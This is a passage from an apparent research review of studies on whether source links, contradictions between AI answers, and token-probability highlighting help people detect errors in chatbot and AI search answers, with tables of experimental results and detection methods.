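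Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that allowed for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, so random citations kept only about a third of that gain, or about 0.13 points. This only weakly supports Ding and colleagues' conclusion that people trust cited answers more even when the citations are random. They also found no significant difference in trust between answers whose random citations people had checked and answers with no citations.

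It's not obvious why random citations lowered trust among people who didn't check them. Participants could not tell a random citation from a valid one without using the mouse, and they checked only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The regression also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes such differences look more reliable than they are. If chance does explain the gap, people who don't check citations may trust answers with random ones almost as much as answers with valid ones.

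People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, but here too they chose whether to check. Ding and colleagues think that doubt leads people to check, which would fit the lower ratings. They also expected people who found an irrelevant citation to trust the chatbot less afterward, but found no such decline.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger test with answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, including gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 people saw the answers with links, and another group of 814 saw the same answers without them. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, which the researchers averaged into one trust score. Links raised the score by 0.09 points, a very small effect that was still statistically significant in a stricter check (p = 0.03).

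In some answers with links, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not significantly different from zero. People with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people without them, but a bad link did not change how long they spent or how often they clicked. Even on the first answer, which people examined longest, a bad link did not significantly reduce trust.

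Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. Their design supports a narrower claim, that people rarely notice or mind one bad link in an answer. Each participant saw only three answers with a planted bad link. The researchers left the other links in those answers unchanged, so they did not test answers in which every link was bad.

Still, these results fit the click data. People who don't open a link usually can't tell whether it is any good, so a worthless link can make an answer seem about as credible as a sound one would. Nobody seems to have run the most useful version of Kim and colleagues' experiment, which would include both right and wrong answers, and links that are sometimes irrelevant or false.

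### How often do citations support the answer?

Whether links help in practice depends partly on what AI search engines cite. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get AI search engines to cite them, describes a study in which Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 98,020 claims and classed about 11% as insufficiently supported. The figure is approximate because it depends on whether the researchers could retrieve the cited pages and how they judged support.

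That figure is not the error rate of AI search, because a page can support a false claim. The survey also reports that Vykopal and colleagues (2026) found between 71.4% and 86.3% of cited sources credible, depending on the AI assistant and the topic. When an answer is wrong because its source is wrong, a user who opens the link will find that the two agree, and may become more confident in the error. A careful user may also reject a correct claim because its citation is irrelevant.

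Two of the answers that Li and Aral collected from Google contained errors, and both show how a link can help. An answer about policies to fight inflation included measures against deflation and cited an article whose title was about fighting deflation. Another answer limited a recommendation for vaccine boosters to people aged 19 to 26, while the article it cited gave a much wider age range. A user could have caught the first mistake from the article's title, but would have had to find the right passage to catch the second.

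Links can also lead to text written by an AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four popular AI search engines, ran the cited pages through an AI detector, and found that some were AI-generated. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a detector used by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated, though detectors make mistakes. An AI-written page may well be accurate, but it is a weaker check on the answer because the language model that wrote it may have made a similar mistake.

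A citation doesn't prove that the model used the source, either. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that people tend to assume a cited document influenced the statement beside it, but that nobody has verified this. If readers only want to know whether an answer is right, whether the model used the source matters less than whether the source supports the answer. It matters more if they treat the citation as an account of how the model reached its answer, as some of Kim and colleagues' interviewees did.

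### Making the evidence easier to check

If people rarely open links because checking takes effort, designers can make checking easier by putting the evidence closer to the answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of systems that tie generated text to evidence, found that 62% of studies placed citations directly after claims. A few systems instead quote the relevant passage, or highlight a phrase in the answer and the matching phrase in the source, so users don't have to search a page for the evidence.

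*Traceable Text* (2024) tested AI-written summaries of patients' medical records in which phrase-level links connected each passage to its source in the record. With these links, readers answered questions about the record faster, and they gave markedly more correct answers where the summary contained made-up information. Such links suit this task well because the summary only has to match the record, and a reader who follows a link can see whether it does.

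Research questions are harder because sources can disagree. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that splits a cited sentence into separate claims and counts the passages for and against each one. Users can read the passages in place, open them in the original paper, and follow their citations to other papers. In a lab study, 15 students reviewed the evidence for one claim with this display and for another with a tool for asking a chatbot about the same papers, spending ten minutes on each. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence.

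A doctoral student who didn't know which tool each person had used graded the rewritten claims. The average overall grade was 4.00 with the new display and 2.87 with the chatbot, and claims rewritten with the new display were also graded as more factually correct (4.13 against 3.07). Six of the eight rewritten claims that took account of evidence on both sides came from people using the new display. One participant said that with the chatbot, users had to think of questions that might turn up contrary evidence.

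This is good evidence that the display helps people who have set out to review a claim. Because the researchers told everyone to check, the experiment can't show whether people would use the display unprompted. The researchers also didn't measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. A language model sorted the passages into supporting and contradicting ones. Kambhamettu and colleagues found its sorting largely accurate, but a user who relied only on the counts would be trusting another AI judgement.

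Making an answer easier to trace can also backfire. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and colour the matching phrases in their step-by-step answers. These links led back to the question, not to an outside source. The researchers gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge whether each answer to an arithmetic or reading question was correct. They randomly assigned students to see the answers with or without highlights, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

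| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students decided about a quarter faster with highlights, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, up from 28% without them. The gain on right answers was small compared with how much students varied, so it is less certain than the loss on wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues still expect highlights to raise total accuracy in real use, because models are right more often than wrong.

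The results probably differ from those for the medical summaries because links expose only some kinds of error. A coloured number in an arithmetic answer shows the student where the number came from, but not whether the model should have added or multiplied it. Tracing the colours therefore won't reveal the mistake in a wrong solution that copies every number correctly. In the medical task, the error was a statement that did not match the record, so readers could find it by following the link. Fok and Weld's argument about checkable explanations therefore seems to hold for links too.

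People may also see the warning and accept the AI's work anyway. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an AI's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims, then marks which parts of the answer have support, which lack it, and what the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers used it and a simpler interface for two scholarly editing tasks. The new interface made unsupported claims easier to find, and the researchers trusted the AI significantly less when using it. They still relied on its edits because the alternative was to do the demanding work themselves.

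## Do visible contradictions put people on their guard?

A source link helps only the people who open it, but a contradiction can reveal an error without outside evidence. Readers who notice that two statements can't both be true know that at least one is false, though they may not know which.

An answer can contradict itself. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, one ChatGPT answer said both that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted them twice. A model can also contradict its earlier replies. One interviewee saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. Two different models can disagree with each other. An answer can also conflict with the source it cites, like the Google answer on vaccine boosters that gave a narrower age range than the article it linked to.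 Users have to open the source to find that last conflict, but an interface can show them the others directly.

### When an answer contradicts itself

In their experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers.

The reply about Brazil gave South America's population as 430 million, two thirds of which would be about 287 million, but gave Brazil's as only 213 million. Another reply said skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third said the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, then mentioned echidnas, which don't either.

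The table covers all the wrong answers, with and without links:

| Explanation shown with the wrong answer | Decisions | Accepted the wrong answer | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 461 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Contradictory | 155 | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| None | 616 | about 73% | about 27% |

The difference between consistent and contradictory explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.002). But people accepted wrong answers almost as often with a contradictory explanation as with none, and that gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the added persuasiveness of an explanation without making people much warier than an answer alone did.

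People accepted the wrong answer about seven times in ten even when the text contradicted itself. Some may not have read as far as the contradiction, and in the Brazil reply they had to compare two large numbers to notice it. Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself.

The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study arose naturally in the replies to three questions and were not assigned at random. Those questions may have differed from the other nine in ways that made the wrong answer easier to reject. All three contradictory explanations also contained the facts needed for the right answer. For example, a reader could use the two water percentages to choose lungs without noticing the contradiction. A contradiction between two equally plausible dates would not show the reader which date was right.

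The experiment also can't show whether contradictions cause underreliance, because none of the right answers contained one. A model can easily reach the right conclusion but get a supporting detail wrong. If Theta had correctly said "no" about Brazil but given two different populations for the country, some people might have rejected the whole reply.

### Arguments for both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a conflict in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool readers. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

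The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw both the explanation and the paragraphs. The last group saw ChatGPT's argument that the claim was true beside its argument that the claim was false, with no verdict.

The table shows the share of correct decisions when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong. The last two columns show d′ (discrimination) and c (lean), calculated from those shares. Agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it, even in the groups that didn't see it.

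| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

Arguments for both sides helped people avoid more of ChatGPT's errors than a single explanation did, but also made them miss more of its correct verdicts. Both differences were statistically significant. With ChatGPT right 78% of the time, this works out to an overall accuracy of about 76% with one explanation and 69% with both sides. Showing both sides would lead to higher accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time.

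This is because people told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well with one argument or two, as the d′ column shows. Almost the whole change was in how readily they sided with ChatGPT. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by contrast, found that two-sided explanations improved this ability. With only 16 people in each group, Si and colleagues could have missed a moderate improvement.

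ChatGPT could often argue the wrong side convincingly. For example, given the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers, it gave his rank as third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it. Torre did rank fifth, but a reader who didn't already know this had no way to tell which number ChatGPT had made up.

In their written comments, workers who saw both sides most often said they chose the more convincing argument (41.8%). In another 26.9% of cases, they noticed that both arguments supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side and conceded the point, which was a useful clue.

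People made more correct decisions with the Wikipedia paragraphs than with the two-sided arguments when ChatGPT was right, and about as many when it was wrong, though neither difference was significant. The paragraphs took 2.5 minutes per claim to read, compared with one minute for a single explanation.

The group with one explanation also gave some support to Kim and colleagues' finding. When these workers correctly rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason they gave was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself (40.7%). For example, one claim said that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then said that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

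### Several answers from one model

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people see more than one answer. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. The researchers edited the passages to differ mainly in the country named.

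Some participants had given a different answer from the AI before they read anything. The table shows how many of those who then read three passages switched to the answer that most of the passages gave:

| Three passages | Majority was right | Majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 11 of 12 (92%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

One dissenting passage made people about 20 percentage points less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups are too small for precise estimates, but there is no sign in these numbers that disagreement helped people judge which answer was correct. Eleven of the 16 people who started with the right answer gave it up when two passages contradicted it, even though the third supported it.

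Many participants chose the answer that most of the passages gave. One was confident that the answer was Germany because two of the three passages named it. Others wrote that the conflict had made them read more carefully, and there is some evidence that it did. Participants also answered questions about the passages, and after statistical adjustment, those who read two conflicting passages scored higher than the comparison group. Conflict had no significant effect on the scores of people who read three passages, perhaps because three were too many to compare.

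Lee and colleagues therefore recommend showing two answers when a model is fairly unreliable and one when it is right more than 90% of the time. Their experiment used only one question, which is limited evidence for this recommendation. They also didn't measure switching among people who saw two conflicting passages, because there was no majority to follow. They found that this display improved reading comprehension, which doesn't show that people accepted fewer wrong answers.

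In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university either one answer from GPT-4 or ten at once. One version of the ten-answer display coloured similar passages to make them easier to compare. The researchers found no significant differences in trust or mental workload, though a study this small could miss real differences. Several participants treated agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. But one thought the varied answers showed how much the model knew, so people don't always take variation as a warning.

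### Disagreement between AI advisers

Asking several models should give stronger evidence than asking one model several times, if the models make different mistakes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers on 260 Japanese crowd workers. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that predict by following a series of yes-or-no tests. GPT-4o turned the trees' reasons into sentences.

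Each worker made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered once alone and again after seeing the advice. Every adviser was right 70% of the time. The table averages the three tasks and shows how often people switched to the advisers' majority view when it differed from their own first answer:

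| Advice | Switched when advice was right | Switched when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 46% | 41% |
| Three advisers, all agreeing | 68% | 68% |
| Three advisers, two against one | 38% | 33% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that one dissenting adviser reduces the pressure to conform, which is true compared with a unanimous panel. Compared with a single adviser, though, the split panel lowered switching by only about eight points, while the unanimous panel raised it by more than 20. Agreement seems to have affected people more than disagreement did, and it made them equally willing to adopt right and wrong advice.

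People's confidence in their own answers also rose when the three advisers agreed and fell when they didn't. Total accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but not on the reoffending task. With five advisers, it wasn't significantly higher than with one on any task. When the five split three to two, people's answers after seeing the advice weren't significantly more accurate than their first answers.

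The panels' agreements and disagreements arose naturally, and the cases they agreed on probably differed in difficulty from those they disagreed on. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of seeing disagreement with the effect of facing a harder case.

Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem in their used-car experiment. They had GPT-5.1 judge whether each car's asking price was reasonable, once from photographs, once from written specifications, and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. The researchers could therefore compare decisions about the same cars when the agreement or conflict was visible and when it was hidden. They chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

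| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts agreed** | | |
| Right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Verdicts disagreed** | | |
| Right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible disagreement had almost no effect, while visible agreement made people accept more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. In this experiment, agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Total accuracy on the cars with visible agreement rose by 3.8 percentage points because the AI was usually right, but people caught a third fewer of its errors.

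The participants may not have known what to make of the disagreement, since nothing on the screen presented it as a warning. Disagreement also didn't predict errors in this study, and participants got no feedback that could have shown them this. In a real system where it did predict errors, users might learn to pay attention to it. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would remove the false reassurance, but they haven't tested this.

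Other experiments have found that disagreement makes people resist advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right.

### How software can find contradictions

Few users will ask the same question five times and compare the replies line by line, but software can do it for them. A typical method works like this:

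1. Ask the model the same question several times, and keep all the answers.
2. Split each answer into short claims that each state one fact, such as "Brazil has about 213 million people".
3. Pair up claims about the same thing. Five answers with ten claims each would otherwise produce 1,225 possible pairs, most of them unrelated.
4. Give each pair to a model that judges whether one claim supports the other, contradicts it, or has no bearing on it. Researchers call this task natural language inference.
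5. Mark the conflicting claims for the user, or count how many answers support each version.

The same test can compare claims within one answer, or compare an answer with a document it cites.

Swoopes and colleagues gave GPT-4 a logic puzzle that shows why it matters which claims the software compares. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Which of them has an older brother? The answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten replies, GPT-4 began eight by naming Keira. Software that picked the most common answer would therefore have been wrong. In five of those eight replies, however, GPT-4 also wrote that Keira's brother must be younger than Keira, so a check for contradictions within each reply could have caught those five errors.

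Comparing answers can't catch an error that the model makes every time, and it often misses one that the model makes most of the time. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, five independent samples will all repeat it in 59% of cases (0.9⁵), and the user will see no contradiction. These may well be the most dangerous errors, because the user may take five matching answers for five pieces of evidence.

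Checking for contradictions within a single answer also misses many errors. Nine of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were consistent, so even software that caught every contradiction would have flagged only a quarter of them. If a contradiction lowers acceptance from 83.3% to 69.7%, and a quarter of wrong explanations contain one, acceptance across all wrong explanations falls by an average of only about 3.4 percentage points. Highlighting the contradictions could make that drop larger, since some readers must have overlooked them.

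Asking several models is one way to find errors that a single model repeats. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* proposes treating each model as a fallible source and combining their answers statistically, taking into account that different answers can have similar meanings. This works better when the models make different mistakes. If several models learned the same popular misconception from similar training text, they will give the same wrong answer.

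Software can also flag differences that don't matter. In Kim and colleagues' study, the right and wrong replies about Brazil gave South America's population as about 440 million and 430 million, but either figure leads to the right answer. When Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT replies, the most common difference was that one reply paraphrased the other. If an interface marked every difference, users might start to ignore the marks or doubt right answers.

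Kim and colleagues propose automatically detecting and highlighting contradictions, and Lee and colleagues suggest gradually revealing the differences between answers. Neither team has tested its proposal on users. A good test would randomly assign the highlighting and include correct answers that contain a contradictory detail, because people are most likely to wrongly reject those when they see a contradiction cue.

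## What does a highlighted word say about the model's uncertainty?

Before a language model writes each token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Probability highlighting relies on these probabilities, which chatbots normally hide.

### From token probabilities to a coloured word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe a typical method, which they built for an experiment with medical questions:

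1. Record the logarithm of each token's probability as the model writes.
2. Drop punctuation and formatting symbols.
3. Average the logarithms over the tokens that make up each word.
4. Compute the word's uncertainty as 1 − exp(average log probability), which runs from 0 to 1.
5. Colour the background of each word, with darker red for more uncertainty. Users can set a threshold below which words stay unmarked.

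Suppose a model writes "Viking raiders wore horned helmets", with these invented probabilities:

| Word | Token probabilities | Average log probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viking | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| raiders | "raid" 0.10, "ers" 0.90 | −1.20 | 0.70 |
| wore | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| horned | "horn" 0.94, "ed" 0.99 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| helmets | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the interface marks only "raiders", which is correct. The error is "horned", because the horned Viking helmet is a myth, but that word has almost the lowest uncertainty in the sentence.

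Averaging can also hide uncertainty about one part of a word. If a model writes a year as "20" with probability 0.99 and "02" with probability 0.30, the average gives an uncertainty of 0.46, and the year stays unmarked. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) instead gives each word the uncertainty of its most uncertain token. With the formula above, the year's uncertainty would then be 0.70, which is high enough for it to be marked.

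### Improbable words that are right, and probable words that are wrong

"Raiders" is improbable because "warriors", "fighters" or "men" would have done just as well, and the probabilities of all the candidates must add up to 1. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. When they asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but "U.S. of A." a lower one. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) shows a model writing "At" with a probability of 0.252, while "After" had 0.222 and "Now" 0.173. By the formula above, "At" would have an uncertainty of 0.75, although the choice may only have affected the phrasing.

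A false word can be highly probable because the training text often repeats the mistake, as with the Viking helmets. But models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had consistently answered correctly and asked them again in a new context, such as a child wanting help with a school project. The model then got some of them wrong. For each measure of certainty, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, yet 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were above it. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), found 9% to 43%.

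Errors can also make later errors look more certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In small Qwen3 models, entropy jumped at the start of an unsupported claim but fell by half within one token. For example, once a model has invented a university for a scientist, it continues from text that includes that university, so an invented degree from there may no longer be improbable. Highlighting may therefore mark the first false claim and miss the ones that build on it.

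### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well highlighting detects errors. Precision is the share of marked words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that are marked. Both are zero in the Viking sentence. Suppose instead that an answer has 100 words, ten of them wrong, and the interface marks 20 words, including six of the wrong ones. Its precision is 30% and its recall is 60%. With a lower threshold, it might mark 50 words and catch nine of the errors, which would raise recall to 90% but reduce precision to 18%.

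Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) measured both on real text in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They split 157 biographies by ChatGPT into words and short phrases and labelled each one true or false. About 15% were false. The table gives results with probabilities from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, at the threshold that best balanced precision and recall for each method:

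| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 18% | 74% |
| Token entropy | 17% | 86% |
| Focus | 38% | 66% |
| Marking every phrase | 15% | 100% |

Highlighting by token probability was barely more precise than marking every phrase. The average biography had about 120 phrases, 18 of them false. At these rates, token probability would mark about 74 phrases and catch 13 of the false ones. A method called Focus scores only names and other key words, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words. It would mark about 31 phrases and catch 12 of the false ones, but it still often marked correct names.

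One reason for the poor precision is that the models were less certain at the start of a sentence, where there are many ways to continue. But most errors came later in the sentence. About 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 36% of the last six.

These figures may understate what highlighting can do, because ChatGPT wrote the text and other models supplied the probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that probabilities from a second model measure that model's uncertainty, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Products face the same problem when a developer doesn't share its model's probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek do share theirs with programmers.

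### Other signals that could drive the highlighting

An interface could colour text using something other than token probability:

| Signal | What it measures | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How strongly the model favoured each token | Almost nothing, given access | Unusual wording, confident errors |
| Predicted edits | The chance that a user would change the text | Records of many people's edits | Errors that people overlook |
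| Agreement across samples | How often other answers to the same question repeat the same words | Several extra answers | Errors the model repeats, harmless rewording |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across answers | Several extra answers, plus comparisons between them | Errors the model repeats |
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives when asked how sure it is | One extra instruction | Overconfidence |
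| Separate fact-checker | Whether outside evidence supports each claim | Many searches and model calls | Missing evidence, the checker's own errors |

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of highlighting AI-written code, one based on predicted edits and the other on token probability. They had six programmers correct each of three programs, then marked the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. They also marked about the same amount of code by low token probability. One program, which converted numbers to base 7, added a stray "0" to every result. The edit-based method marked only that "0", while the probability-based method marked correct keywords such as "class" and "if".

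This comparison favors the edit-based method, because its predictions came from people who had already corrected the same three programs. A general version would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. The signal can also miss errors. Without the "0", the base 7 program passed all the tests the programmers had but still failed in one rare case, and nothing marked that fault.

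**Agreement and semantic entropy.** The simplest way to measure agreement is to count words. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a method that scores each token by how often it, or a close synonym, appears across several sampled answers. But answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. The score then depends on the share of answers, p, in each group:

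semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the uncertainty score is 0. If eight share one meaning and two share another, it is 0.50, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. For a long text, the software breaks it into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. The software can therefore mark a doubtful claim, but not a particular word within it.

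Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had a discrimination score of 0.79 (0.5 is chance). Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, but the grouping can be too strict. In one case, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly reported uncertainty.

Like any method that compares samples, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time. It also seems to miss errors that follow from other errors. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that came right after another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The later false claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

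A separate checker can catch confident errors because it looks for outside evidence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Claude with web search on Wikipedia passages with false details inserted. Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. But one sentence can require checking dozens of claims, each with several searches, which is too slow and expensive to do while the model writes.

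The researchers therefore used the checker's labels to train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probes had discrimination scores of 0.87 to 0.90, while token entropy and semantic entropy both scored about 0.71. Token entropy scored higher on short trivia answers, at 0.84. A probe adds almost no delay, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders.

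Even a good detector will mostly produce false alarms if errors are rare. The best probe caught 72% of the false details when set to flag 10% of the true ones. If 15% of details are false, as in the ChatGPT biographies, about 56% of the details it flags will be false. If only 2% are false, that falls to 13%. So as models make fewer mistakes, the same detector becomes less precise, and users have less reason to check what it flags.

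### How well calibrated are current models?

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, tends to make a model's confidence less accurate. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations for *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

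The researchers' explanation is that ordinary text prediction penalises bad calibration. If a model gives 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability. Training that rewards preferred answers doesn't penalise bad calibration in this way. Of three versions of one Mistral model, the original and the one trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated, but the one trained on preferences was not. Testing may make this worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

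Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports a method that improved it without making answers less accurate. Poor calibration also may not matter much for highlighting, which only has to rank doubtful words above safe ones. If post-training raised every probability by the same amount, moving the threshold would fix the problem. Overconfidence does more harm when it pushes the probabilities of both right and wrong words close to 100%. Simhi and colleagues found signs of this in one Mistral model, where about 20% of wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5 before post-training and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 afterwards.

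Highlighting is also harder to interpret when a model reasons step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning made models poorly calibrated on mathematics, sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. Such a model has usually reached its answer during the reasoning, so the words in the final answer may have high probabilities even if the reasoning included a doubtful step.

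Stated confidence is often a worse guide to accuracy than token probability, at least in small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

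Larger models vary more in how well they report their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions and asked how sure they were of each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random with 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration, and some questions were odd, such as one asking for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.

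*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and found that their stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. One DeepSeek model's stated confidence was almost the same for both.

Models' internal activity may hold better information about their accuracy than the confidence they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in that activity, and the signal was almost unrelated to stated confidence. This fits with the success of Obeso and colleagues' probes. Developers publish little that would help anyone choose among these signals. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude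 Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

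## Does highlighting uncertain words help people find errors?

Dictation software guesses which words a person said and can estimate how likely each guess is to be right. *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) tested whether underlining low-confidence words in red helped people find the software's mistakes. Overall, people found errors no faster and no more accurately than in plain text. They found more of the underlined errors but fewer of the others.

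An average effect of zero can therefore mean that people catch more of the marked errors but fewer of the unmarked ones. People checking dictation also have an advantage over chatbot users, because they usually know what the speaker said and can correct a marked word at once. Someone who sees a marked word in a medical answer may not know what should replace it.

### When the marks are in the right place

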